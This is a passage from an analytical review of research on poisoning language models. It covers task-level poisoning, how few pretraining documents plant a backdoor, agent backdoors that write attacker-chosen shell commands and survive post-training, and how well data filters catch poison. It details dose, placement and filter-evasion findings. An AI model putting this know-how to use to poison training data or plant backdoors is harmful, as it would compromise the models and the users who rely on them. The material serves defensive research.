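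Some attacks worked better on a neighbouring task than on their target. Two models were poisoned to put a person's name into stories built around facts. They did so in only 20% and 18% of those stories, but in 79% and 81% of stories on a different story-writing task.

These leaks may be worse than usual because the follow-up used up to 50 poisoned examples with five mentions each, and all 108 models were versions of Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest spillover of the twelve models in *PoisonForge*. The leaks help defenders because a tester who samples widely has a fair chance of seeing the planted word without knowing the target task.

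### More mentions and shorter responses

Repeating the planted word greatly increased ASR in every model. In fixed mode, the average ASR was 57.7% with five mentions in each poisoned response and 26.0% with one. In category mode, the averages were 50.4% and 21.1%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the amount of training signal, since ten examples with five mentions each give the model 50 chances to learn the word. Part of the gain may also come from the scoring, because an answer counts as a success if the word appears once, and a model that has learned to repeat the word has more chances to produce it.

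Using more poisoned examples also usually made the attack more successful. On the task of writing stories around facts, doubling the number from 10 to 20 raised the ASR of Qwen-2-7B in seven of eight designs. With a fixed name and five mentions, it rose from 4.8% to 28.6%. In the eighth design, a fixed place mentioned once, it fell from 19.6% to 9.0%, which suggests that single runs are noisy.

Longer responses were harder to poison. With a fixed word mentioned once, the average ASR was 33.7% for short responses, 26.0% for medium and 11.4% for long. The rate fell furthest for people's names, from 31.4% to 2.4%. The figures include an exception to Sun and colleagues' claim that success falls with length in every model and for every kind of word. For Qwen-2-7B with a planted year, the rate was 35.1% for short responses, 4.4% for medium and 13.2% for long.

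PoisonForge attributes the decline to dilution, because one word in a thousand contributes very little to the training loss. It tests this by moving the word while keeping the task and the length the same. Placing the year in the first fifth of each long response raised the ASR on Qwen-2-7B from 13.2% to 45.6%, and doing the same with the place name raised it from 15.4% to 55.6%. Placing the word in the last fifth also helped, with rates of 32.2% and 43.8%. Since the word was no less diluted in either position, a more natural reading is that a model learns a word more easily when it always appears in roughly the same place.

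Even that may be wrong, because the position effect did not reproduce in the follow-up. The effect of length has better support. When Sun and colleagues shortened the poisoned stories in eight designs but kept every mention of the planted word, the ASR rose by a median of 26 points over three training seeds. Shortening the stories also made the planted word denser, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of density.

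### Years as a learned category

In category mode, each poisoned response uses some member of a class, and the test counts any member as a success. With five mentions, the average ASR was 77.9% for years, 59.4% for Central American countries, 51.4% for birds and 12.7% for male pop singers. The rate for years was higher than in fixed mode, where planting 1997 succeeded 64.5% of the time.

The ten poisoned poems contained only seven different years. The test counted years from 1970 to 2025, and after training, the models used an average of 39 of these 56 years in their 500 test poems. About 32 of the 39 had never appeared in the poison, so the models had evidently learned to put a year in a poem, not just to repeat the seven they had seen.

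| Category | Members the test counts | In the poison | In the outputs (average) | New in the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 56 | 7 | 39 | 82% |
| Birds | 22 | 3 | 12 | 75% |
| Central American countries | 7 | 2 | 5 | 52% |
| Male pop singers | 86 | 3 | 7 | 53% |

For singers, however, most of the names in the outputs were the two or three from the poison, and many models produced no new ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that names are too varied for a model to infer the class from so few examples. But some of the gap may be measurement error. The follow-up notes that the benchmark's list of singers omits Justin Bieber, whom some poisoned poems of this type mention, so a model that learned his name would have scored nothing for it.

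A defender who looks for one suspiciously frequent word could miss a poisoned category, because the mentions are spread over dozens of words. When the category is years, counting the share of answers that contain any year would reveal the poisoning. That share has to be compared with a baseline for each task, because years are common in some kinds of writing. On a task about health facts, the unpoisoned models in the follow-up used one of the listed years in up to 24% of responses.

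Words that are common on the web also tended to be easier to plant. "Birds" and "1997" each occur more than 100 million times in the web text that Sun and colleagues searched, while the planted place and person each occur 6 or 7 million times. With a fixed word and five mentions, the correlation between frequency and ASR was 0.30. But the comparison uses four words, each of a different kind, so it cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of meaning. Shu et al. found the reverse in AutoPoison, where an invented brand was the easiest to plant.

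### Which choices predict success

Sun and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each factor and ASR over the 864 results. Rank correlations run from −1 to 1. The second column of figures shows the correlations with the other factors held constant.

| Factor | Correlation with ASR | With other factors held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Target task | +0.41 | +0.46 |
| Response length | −0.43 | −0.40 |
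| Number of mentions | +0.30 | +0.37 |
| Kind of planted word | +0.21 | +0.26 |
| Category mode instead of fixed | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Model size | +0.06 | +0.05 |

The figure for the target task is partly true by construction, because the researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty before calculating it. The figure for mode averages opposite effects, since category mode helped with years (+0.40) and hurt with animals (−0.45).

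Model size has the weakest relationship, and it is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). This is too little evidence for Sun and colleagues' conclusion that size does not drive vulnerability, because the 864 results come from only twelve models, and the two largest both belong to the Qwen-2 family. Within that family, the average ASR on poems was 30% at 3 billion parameters, 37% at 7 billion, 52% at 14 billion and 48% at 32 billion. Among the related Qwen2.5 models in the follow-up, the number of attacks that reached 60% rose from 4 of 12 at 3 billion parameters to 6 at 7 billion and 7 at 14 billion. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) also found larger models more susceptible on average, with Gemma-2 as a likely exception. Size therefore seems to matter less than the design of the poison, but it may still matter.

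Reliably predicting ASR from the design alone would save a lot of training. Sun and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to sort designs into high (above 50%), medium and low (below 20%) success using model size and the four design choices. On poems, it was right 71.2% of the time for models left out of its training data. Its accuracy was much lower on the other tasks, at 47.9% for stories from summaries and 37.8% for stories around facts, mostly because it predicted that they would be as easy to poison as poems.

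The researchers then added the average length of the task's input, reasoning that a long input leaves the model less freedom to insert a word. A poem's title has about 3 words, an event summary 35 and a list of facts 56. Accuracy rose to 74.7% and 82.6%. The researchers attribute the gain to the new feature, but the training data also changed. The classifier had previously learned from poems alone, and now it learned from two tasks and predicted the third.

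Because each task has only one input length, the classifier may have learned only that poems are easy and longer inputs are hard. That rule would work when either story task is held out, because the other is in the training data. Predicting poems from the two story tasks would be a better test, but the paper doesn't report that result. It also doesn't report how well always guessing "low" would do on the hardest task, where the average ASR was 12.3%. With a dialogue task added, the correlation between input length and ASR is −0.80, but with four tasks a random ordering would fit at least that well one time in six.

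### Do the training settings offer any protection?

Two comparisons in *PoisonForge* seem to suggest simple defences. The first is between LoRA and full fine-tuning, which had average ASRs of 43.1% and 4.7% on three models. Applying LoRA to more of the network's layers gave a similar average of 44.1%. Full fine-tuning had a low ASR on all three models, with 9.0% for Gemma-2-9B, 2.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.1% for Qwen-2-7B.

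However, the learning rate was ten times higher in the LoRA runs, and the follow-up shows that learning rate can greatly affect ASR. In it, Sun and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with 50 or 100 poisoned examples that planted people's names. At a learning rate of 0.000005, none of 36 models reached an ASR of 60%. At 0.00001, the rate *PoisonForge* had used for full fine-tuning, 16 of 36 did, and the highest reached 90%.

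Full fine-tuning therefore does not protect against an attacker who can add five or ten times as many poisoned examples. With the original ten poisoned examples, it may help, or the lower learning rate may explain the whole difference. Running LoRA at the lower rate or full fine-tuning at the higher one would settle this, but neither paper reports such a run. The fully fine-tuned models may also have learned less of everything. Their benchmark scores moved by about 0.4 points on average, compared with 0.8 for LoRA, and Sun and colleagues did not check how well either group had learned the 20 clean tasks.

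Theory does not resolve the question either. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* predicts that LoRA is more robust to triggered backdoors, which its experiments support, but less robust to untargeted poisoning, which only tries to make a model less accurate. Task-level poisoning is neither of these. The paper also identifies LoRA's rank as an important factor, but *PoisonForge* used only a rank of 64.

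The second comparison concerns which tokens count towards the loss. Developers often compute it only on the response. The alternative is to include the instruction as well, so that the model also learns to predict the user's request. If R is the number of response tokens and I the number of instruction tokens, and the loss is a plain average over tokens, the response's share of it falls from 1 to

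$$\frac{R}{I + R}$$

When the prompt and response are equally long, computing the loss on the full text instead of only the response halves the planted word's weight. On the same three models, full-text loss cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 38.6% to 17.7%.

This comparison is fairer than the one between LoRA and full fine-tuning, because both sides used LoRA and the same poison designs. Sun and colleagues call full-text loss a simple mitigation, but a developer couldn't have known in advance how well it would work on a given model. It came close to being one for Qwen-2-7B, where the ASR fell from 37.1% to 4.4%, with no planted words in 7 of the 16 designs. The ASR fell only from 45.3% to 22.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 33.5% to 26.3% for Gemma-2-9B.

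Full-text loss also gives clean responses less weight, so it may weaken the useful training along with the poison. The paper does not measure this. A developer could test it by training one model with full-text loss and another with response-only loss, both on clean data, and comparing how well they follow instructions. If the two did equally well, full-text loss would be worth using as a partial defence, though an attacker might offset it with more poisoned examples or more mentions.

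## How little poisoned text is enough in pretraining tests

AutoPoison, PoisonBench and PoisonForge each kept the amount of training data roughly fixed, so they could not settle whether the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data. The question matters most in pretraining, where the datasets are largest. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the number and the share separately in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

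### 250 documents at four model sizes

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing, which comes to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double their usual amount, so the smallest dataset had 6 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and ran each setup with three random seeds.

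The planted backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because a tester can measure it on a pretrained model without instruction tuning. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets. They judged from the outputs that a rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

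The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. With 250, the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. That figure is an average over all outputs, so it does not show what share of the answers were gibberish.

Testing only three doses is a coarse way to check whether the number of poisoned documents needed is "near-constant". That number lies between 100 and 250, so it could have grown 2.5-fold from the smallest model to the largest without changing any of these outcomes. The learning curves rule out most of that growth. Anthropic, which took part in the study, published charts with it. They show that with 250 poisoned documents, the 600-million-parameter model began to break down about 75% of the way through training, after seeing roughly 190 of them. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models did so at 55% to 60%, after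 about 140 to 150. With 500 documents, all four sizes began to break down at about the same point. Larger models therefore needed no more poisoned documents than small ones, and perhaps slightly fewer.

Model size and dataset size rose together in most of these runs, so a larger model's faster learning could have cancelled the dilution from its extra clean text. The runs on half and double the usual data help separate these effects because they keep model size fixed. The 600-million-parameter model broke down after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens.

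### Why count and share give opposite forecasts

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. For the largest model the poison budget was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model. Someone who had tested only that model could have reported the result as 250 documents or as 0.0035%, and the two figures lead to very different predictions for larger datasets. The last row of the table uses 11 trillion tokens, an estimate that Vassilev and colleagues cite for a model with 520 billion parameters.

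| Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed if 0.0035% were the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 40 billion | 0.001% | 830 |
| 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |
| 11 trillion | 0.000004% | 229,000 |

Planting this backdoor did not require poisoning a fixed share of the dataset. At 260 billion tokens, a fixed share would have meant about 22 times as many documents as the 250 that were enough in the experiment. If attackers did need a fixed share, larger datasets would protect the model, because attackers would have to plant more text. If they need only the same 250 documents however large the dataset is, growth helps them by giving them more places to put those documents.

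Clean text may have diluted the poison so little because it almost never contains the rare trigger, and so almost never trains the model to respond to it differently. Without a trigger, a brand planted in answers about kitchen equipment competes with every clean answer on the subject, and a larger dataset probably contains more of them. Souly and colleagues tested only triggered behaviours, so their count should not be applied to the advertising and task-level attacks of AutoPoison and PoisonForge. The poisoned share also seems to be a natural measure when poison merely makes a model worse, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of that share.

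The figure of 250 counts only documents that reach the training set, and most planted text never does. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that an attacker who tries to plant a comment on a chosen web page gets it into a training set. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on only 3.4% of pages, and in their simulation about 4% of the comments planted on such pages survived text extraction and a standard set of filters. The overall chance is about 0.13% per page tried, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. Graf and colleagues consider that within reach of automated posting, but it would be much more conspicuous than planting only 250 documents.

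### Scattered and concentrated poison

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested other factors by resuming the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints. Here the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. The team varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen so far.

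The amount of clean text a model had already seen did not affect how quickly it learned the backdoor. At the same learning rate, checkpoints taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches learned it equally fast, although the last had seen four times as much clean data as the first.

The model did need more poisoned samples to learn the backdoor when they filled a larger share of a 1,024-sample batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that learning it takes a certain number of successive updates that include poison, and a densely poisoned batch uses many samples in one update. In the checkpoint experiment, every sample in a poisoned batch was poisoned, and strong success took four batches, or about 4,100 samples. That experiment also used a very low learning rate, which may explain some of the extra poison. But the figure of 250 clearly applies to thinly scattered poison, which is also the kind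 a web crawl would be likely to pick up.

### The same test in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this time with a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. They varied the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Their best-fitting equation for the attack success rate, with n examples in total and β of them poisoned, is

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

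By this equation, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 for 80% success, and about 34 in a set of 100,000. If the attacker had to poison the same share of both sets, the larger one would require 3,000. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data can produce a different equation, so this one is more reliable for describing these runs than for predicting others.

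The design made it easier to find that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. For every poisoned example, the researchers added one clean example in which the model refuses a harmful request without the trigger. These refusals were the clean examples most similar to the poison, and their ratio to it stayed fixed while the unrelated, harmless instructions grew a hundredfold. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a developer could have weakened the backdoor by adding thousands more clean refusals.

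The result held for a different model and behaviour. Using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the researchers trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch into German. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 100,000. The learning rate had a far larger effect than the amount of clean data. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90, so that number is constant only for a given training recipe.

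In PoisonBench's fitted equation for preference data, a tenfold cut in the share of poisoned examples nearly eliminated the attack's effect. This does not contradict the pretraining results, because the number of poisoned examples also fell tenfold.

The position of the poisoned examples mattered more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. The attack worked best when they were scattered at random. When they all came first, training on the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor, which was almost gone after 100,000 of them. About 100 poisoned examples worked when placed at the end with a constant learning rate, but the attack mostly failed if the learning rate fell towards zero by the end, as it does in many training recipes.

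### Clean training after the poison

In the Pythia runs, further clean pretraining also weakened the backdoor, but slowly. Souly and colleagues compared backdoors produced by three ways of mixing in the poison. All three backdoors started with a success rate close to 100%, then faded at different speeds over at least 1,700 clean steps. The researchers saw no pattern clear enough to draw a conclusion. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took many times more training than the one before.

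Clean training also made the backdoor harder to find. Just after the poisoned batches, the model sometimes switched to German on phrases that resembled the trigger. Those mistakes disappeared quickly during clean training, well before the backdoor did. An auditor who tests phrases similar to the trigger will therefore see fewer switches to German in a finished model than in a freshly poisoned one.

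Training aimed directly at the planted behaviour was much more effective. Souly and colleagues trained the German-switching models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. On GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples brought the success rate below 30%, and on Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero. But they knew what the backdoor did when they chose those examples. A developer who doesn't know would have to hope that ordinary post-training covers it, and Souly and colleagues did not post-train their gibberish models.

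### A backdoor that lasts through three stages of post-training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) covers those later stages. The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, and turned them into agents that carry out requests by writing shell commands. The backdoor made the agent write a command chosen by the attacker. All the poison was in the pretraining data, where it made up 0.1% of tokens, or 100 million. That would be roughly 500,000 documents at about 200 tokens each, the length implied by the study's figures for smaller amounts of poison.

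Post-training used only clean data. It consisted of instruction tuning on about 144,000 examples, then DPO on 9,369 preference pairs about safety, then reinforcement learning on 200 shell tasks with results a program could check. The tests used two kinds of trigger: a rare string placed in material the agent reads, and a type of ordinary text that can appear in a user's own request. The table gives the share of single samples that contained the planted command, averaged over three training seeds.

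| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, 0.6B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text, 1.7B | 0.1% | 14.1% | 13.6% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text, 4B | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, 4B | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Instruction tuning made the backdoor appear more often instead of removing it. A freshly pretrained model has not learned to answer requests in the agent's format, so it rarely produces any usable command, planted or not. A developer who tested the 4-billion-parameter model only after pretraining would almost never have seen the rare-string backdoor, and would have seen the other one in about 4% of samples. DPO and reinforcement learning then changed little, presumably because neither trained the model to act differently when the trigger was present.

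These figures come from poisoned documents that state the planted rule in ordinary prose. Poison written as sample conversations was far less effective, with a single-sample rate of at most 0.3% in any run after post-training.

The backdoor left normal ability intact, with poisoned and clean models scoring within one percentage point of each other on standard benchmarks after pretraining. Clean models never wrote the planted command, even when the trigger was present, so the poison must have caused the poisoned models to write it.

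The controls are weaker for establishing whether the ordinary-text backdoor depends on its trigger. For the rare string, the researchers ran the same tasks without the trigger, and the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. They report no matched control for the ordinary text. Those prompts asked the agent to set up software, a request that already suits the planted command, and the researchers had deliberately excluded such requests from the rare-string test. Some of the gap between 50.9% and 1.8% may therefore come from the requests rather than the trigger. Running the setup requests with neutral text in place of the trigger would show how much.

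### What 92.7% means when any of 32 samples counts

The study's headline success rate is 92.7%, not 50.9%. The higher figure is Pass@32: the researchers drew 32 samples for each of 995 prompts and counted a prompt as a success if even one sample contained the command. Suppose that the samples are independent and that every prompt has the same chance p of producing the command in a single sample. Then

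$$1-(1-p)^{32} = 0.927 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.073^{1/32} \approx 0.079$$

A backdoor that fired in only 8% of samples for every prompt would still fire at least once in 32 samples for 93% of prompts, which is the headline result. If the rate varies between prompts, the average must be higher than 8% to give the same result, because a prompt that triggers the backdoor in all 32 samples still counts only once. The measured average was 50.9%, which means the rate varies widely. If every prompt had triggered the backdoor half the time, practically none would have gone 32 samples without triggering it, but 7% did.

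The researchers argue for Pass@32 because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for estimating harm, but Pass@32 is not comparable with the single-answer success rates in the other tests. It can also hide differences near the top of the scale. After all post-training, Pass@32 was 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% for the three model sizes, a sevenfold rise, while the single-answer rate rose about seventyfold. A tester should report both, as the researchers do in their appendix.

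### Did larger models hold on to more of the poison?

All three models trained on the same corpus, with the same count and share of poison, so the rise in success must be due to model size. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Results varied widely between seeds, though. With the ordinary-text trigger, Pass@32 ranged from 24% to 84% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 88% to 97% for the 4-billion-parameter one. With the rare-string trigger, the ranges for neighbouring model sizes overlapped.

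Graf and colleagues found the opposite for a different behaviour. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, then gave them clean instruction tuning. The smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference, while the two largest kept less than 15%. However, they measured which of two completions the model assigned a higher probability, not what it wrote, and instruction tuning may affect a mild preference differently from a fixed command. Together with the mixed results on size from PoisonForge and the other fine-tuning tests, this finding is a good reason not to assume that larger models always retain more.

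### Smaller budgets and the two studies compared

The agent researchers also tried smaller budgets, with one run for each. They probably didn't repeat the runs because pretraining one 4-billion-parameter model took 16 graphics processors four and a half days. That is about 1,700 processor-hours, six times the total for all of the *PoisonForge* runs. The table shows Pass@32 for the rare string after all post-training, with 20 to 25 training tokens per parameter, as in Souly and colleagues' main runs.

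| Poisoned documents | 0.6B model, 15B tokens | 1.7B model, 40B tokens | 4B model, 100B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | not run |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not run | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

If a fixed number of poisoned documents had a fixed effect, the success rate would be the same across each row, but it varies widely in the bottom row. Success also doesn't fall steadily as the dataset grows and the poisoned share shrinks. The 20.8% is higher than any of the three 1.7-billion runs at the full 0.1% budget, the best of which reached 9.4%, so chance variation between runs is probably large enough to hide either pattern. With the ordinary-text trigger, 250 documents gave 0% at all three sizes, and 2,500 gave 0% at the two sizes tested.

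At a budget of 0.0005%, the success rate that the abstract describes as "staying positive" is the 1.4% in the table. In single samples, the rate was 0.07%, or about 22 out of 32,000. The effect is tiny but probably real, since the same model never wrote the command on those tasks without the trigger.

| | Souly and colleagues | *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | gibberish | a specific shell command |
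| Largest model | 13B | 4B |
| Budget that clearly worked | 250 documents | about 500,000 documents |
| The same in tokens | 420,000 | 100 million |
| Share of the largest model's data | 0.00016% | 0.1% |
| When success was measured | straight after pretraining | after three stages of clean post-training |

The studies differ too much to conclude that a harmful command takes 2,000 times as many documents as gibberish. The agent study's documents were about an eighth as long as those used by Souly and colleagues, so 250 of them held only about 50,000 tokens. Its 2,500 documents are a fairer comparison, since they held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues used. About that much text reliably produced gibberish in a 13-billion-parameter model, but it produced the planted command in fewer than one in a thousand samples from a 4-billion-parameter model. The harder behaviour,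 the post-training and the form of the poison could each explain the gap. Putting the gibberish models through the same clean post-training would remove the second of these differences.

### Frontier-scale models

Both studies used models far smaller than the largest in use. The model in Vassilev and colleagues' estimate has 40 times the parameters of Souly and colleagues' largest, and trains on about 42 times as many tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant as the dataset grew about 40-fold, from 6 to 260 billion tokens, so applying it to 11 trillion tokens assumes that it stays constant over another increase of about the same size. Anthropic itself says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models or for more harmful behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that getting gibberish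 from a model with 250 documents does not prove that the same number could teach a frontier model to steal data.

The agent researchers expect the danger to be at least as severe at production scale, because success was still rising at 4 billion parameters. They measured that trend on only three model sizes, with 0.1% of the training data poisoned. In an 11-trillion-token corpus, that share would be 11 billion tokens, or about 55 million documents of the length they used. With the smaller amounts that an outsider could more plausibly insert, success was close to zero. They also left out midtraining, a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning in which many developers now train on a smaller set of high-quality text. Nobody knows whether a backdoor would fade during that stage.

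## Filtering training data and checking the filter with planted poison

A developer who removes poison before training does not have to guess whether a backdoor will fade in later stages. But it is hard to know whether a filter works, because real datasets have no labels for the examples an attacker wrote. The developer can test the filter by creating poisoned examples with a generator such as AutoPoison's or PoisonForge's, planting them in a dataset, and running the filter to count how many it catches and how much clean data it deletes.

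### Running the check

The developer works on a copy of the dataset so that no planted example ends up in a released model. They set the filter's threshold on clean data before adding any poison, because choosing it afterwards would fit the filter to the poison they already have. The planted examples should be of several kinds, since a filter that catches a brand name in capital letters may miss a polite refusal.

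Let TP be the number of poisoned examples the filter removes, FN the number it leaves in, and FP the number of clean examples it removes by mistake. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of removed examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the filter removed. F1 combines the two and is low whenever either is low. The developer also needs the false-positive rate, which is the share of clean examples that the filter removed.

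A filter's recall means little without the share of clean data it also discards. Graf and colleagues put planted web comments through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. The filters discarded 94.5% of the pages with planted comments, but they also discarded 92.8% of the pages with natural comments. Most pages failed ordinary rules about length, repetition, language and quality. The filters reduce the amount of poison only because they discard most pages of either kind.

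The check should end with a training run on the data that the filter kept. In tests on models that write code for hardware designs, *SafeTune* (2026) found that filtering the training data lowered the attack success rate only from 94% to 91% on one model and from 96% to 94% on another. A developer who only counted the deleted examples could have thought the data was safe.

### The base-rate problem

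Suppose a dataset of 100,000 examples contains 100 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 90% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. The filter removes 90 poisoned examples and 999 clean ones, so its precision is about 8% and its F1 is 0.15. The table shows the same filter on datasets of the same size with other amounts of poison.

| Poisoned examples in 100,000 | Poison removed | Clean examples removed | Precision |
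|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 10 (0.01%) | 9 | 1,000 | 1% |

A filter's precision or F1 score on a heavily poisoned test set is therefore a poor guide to its score on a lightly poisoned one. Recall and the false-positive rate are better guides because they do not depend directly on how much of the data is poisoned.

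Low precision is a minor problem if the developer simply deletes whatever the filter flags, because this loses only 1% of the clean data. Reading all 1,089 flagged examples at a minute each would take 18 hours, which is tolerable for a fine-tuning set, but manual review would be impractical at the scale of a pretraining corpus. Low precision also makes it hard to tell whether an attack took place, since the filter would flag about 1,000 examples even in a dataset with no poison.

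The ten poisoned examples that the filter misses may matter more than the 999 clean ones it deletes. The equation that Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning runs predicts an attack success rate of 86% for 100 poisoned examples among 100,000, and about 7% for ten. But an attacker who planted 340 examples would still have 34 after filtering, enough for a success rate of about 80%. If success depends only on the number of poisoned examples, a filter with 90% recall forces the attacker to plant ten times as many, and the filter's value depends on how hard that is.

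### Perplexity and loss

Perplexity filters, which delete the least predictable text, catch poison that reads unnaturally. The poisoned samples in *Winter Soldier* (2025) were not designed to look natural, and an off-the-shelf text-quality classifier marked all of them as low quality. A developer would still want to know how much clean text the classifier rejects.

Perplexity filters work less well on poison written by a language model. AutoPoison's refusals had lower perplexity than the clean data, and later tests found the same with other kinds of poison. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) gives an average perplexity of 7.8 for biased machine-written responses and 14.1 for benign ones. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which poisons the worked reasoning that some models train on, a threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned samples also removed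 18% of the clean ones, slightly worse than deleting samples at random.

Wu and colleagues poisoned three benchmark datasets and measured the problem on them. The AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned input has higher perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The last column shows how much poison a filter catches if it may wrongly flag 5% of clean inputs.

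| Dataset | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUC | Poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24.7 | 20.7 | 0.41 | 2.8% |
| TweetEval Sentiment | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0.10 | 0% |
| FalseReject | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0.08 | 0% |

They also tried the loss filter from *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* after two epochs, the point at which it had worked in 2023. It did even worse, with AUCs between 0 and 0.03. The poisoned outputs almost always had lower loss than the clean ones.

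An AUC near zero means the score separates poisoned from clean examples well, but the filter is deleting from the wrong end. Wu and colleagues suggest that filtering in the opposite direction may help, and on their data it probably would. But it would presumably also delete some of the most fluent clean examples, and an attacker who knew about it could ask the oracle for slightly rougher prose. A developer who plants known poison would at least learn which end of the scale it falls on before choosing what to delete.

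### Anomaly detectors and model judges

Anomaly detectors learn what normal examples look like and flag the ones that differ most. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) reports a September 2026 test of three such detectors on a dataset like one a company might collect from its users. The dataset contained 5,040 benign mathematics examples and 100 poisoned ones, which were meant to make the trained model reveal other contributors' questions. The researchers ran each detector on the instructions alone, the responses alone, and both together, and set each run to flag 2% of the examples to match the share that was poisoned.

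Five of the nine runs found no poisoned examples. The best result came from CVDD, a detector that learns several typical contexts for normal text and flags whatever fits none of them. On responses alone, it had a precision of 0.369, a recall of 0.388 and an F1 of 0.378. This means it caught about 38 of the 98 poisoned responses that remained after the researchers removed duplicates, and also flagged about 65 clean ones. A random 2% of the responses would have included about two poisoned ones, so CVDD did better than chance, but most of the poison would still have gone into training. The researchers also gave the detectors help based on how much of the data was poisoned, which a real developer would not know.

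The detector DATE had a recall of 0.400 on instructions, slightly higher than CVDD's best, but a precision of only 0.020. It flagged about 100 instructions, which works out to two of five poisoned instructions found. The 100 poisoned examples therefore seem to have shared only about five different instructions, and removing duplicates hid the repetition. Counting how often each instruction occurs might have exposed this attack faster than any of the three detectors, at least until the attacker varied the wording.

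Furukawa and Oprea also asked a language model to judge each example on its relevance, safety, privacy and similar qualities. The model caught about four of the 98 poisoned examples and flagged about 230 clean ones. Its precision, 1.7%, was no better than chance. The poisoned examples were relevant and looked harmless, so a judge that checked for bad content missed most of them.

Judges do much better on poison that looks strange. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) first tested a judge and a word-frequency filter on a standard set of triggered poison. Each caught all of it and wrongly flagged at most 6% of the other examples. On a subtler kind of poison, each caught less than 6%, even when the researchers told the judge how the attack worked, and flagged clean data about as often. The main weakness of planted-poison checks is that a filter that catches all of one kind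 of poison may miss another, and the developer can only plant kinds that somebody has already thought of.

### Filters that use gradients

Some filters ignore how an example reads and use its gradient to measure what training on it would do to the model. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, compute the gradient for the model's last layer and break it down into independent directions. If σ₁ to σₖ are the strengths of the k largest, the score is

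$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_k}$$

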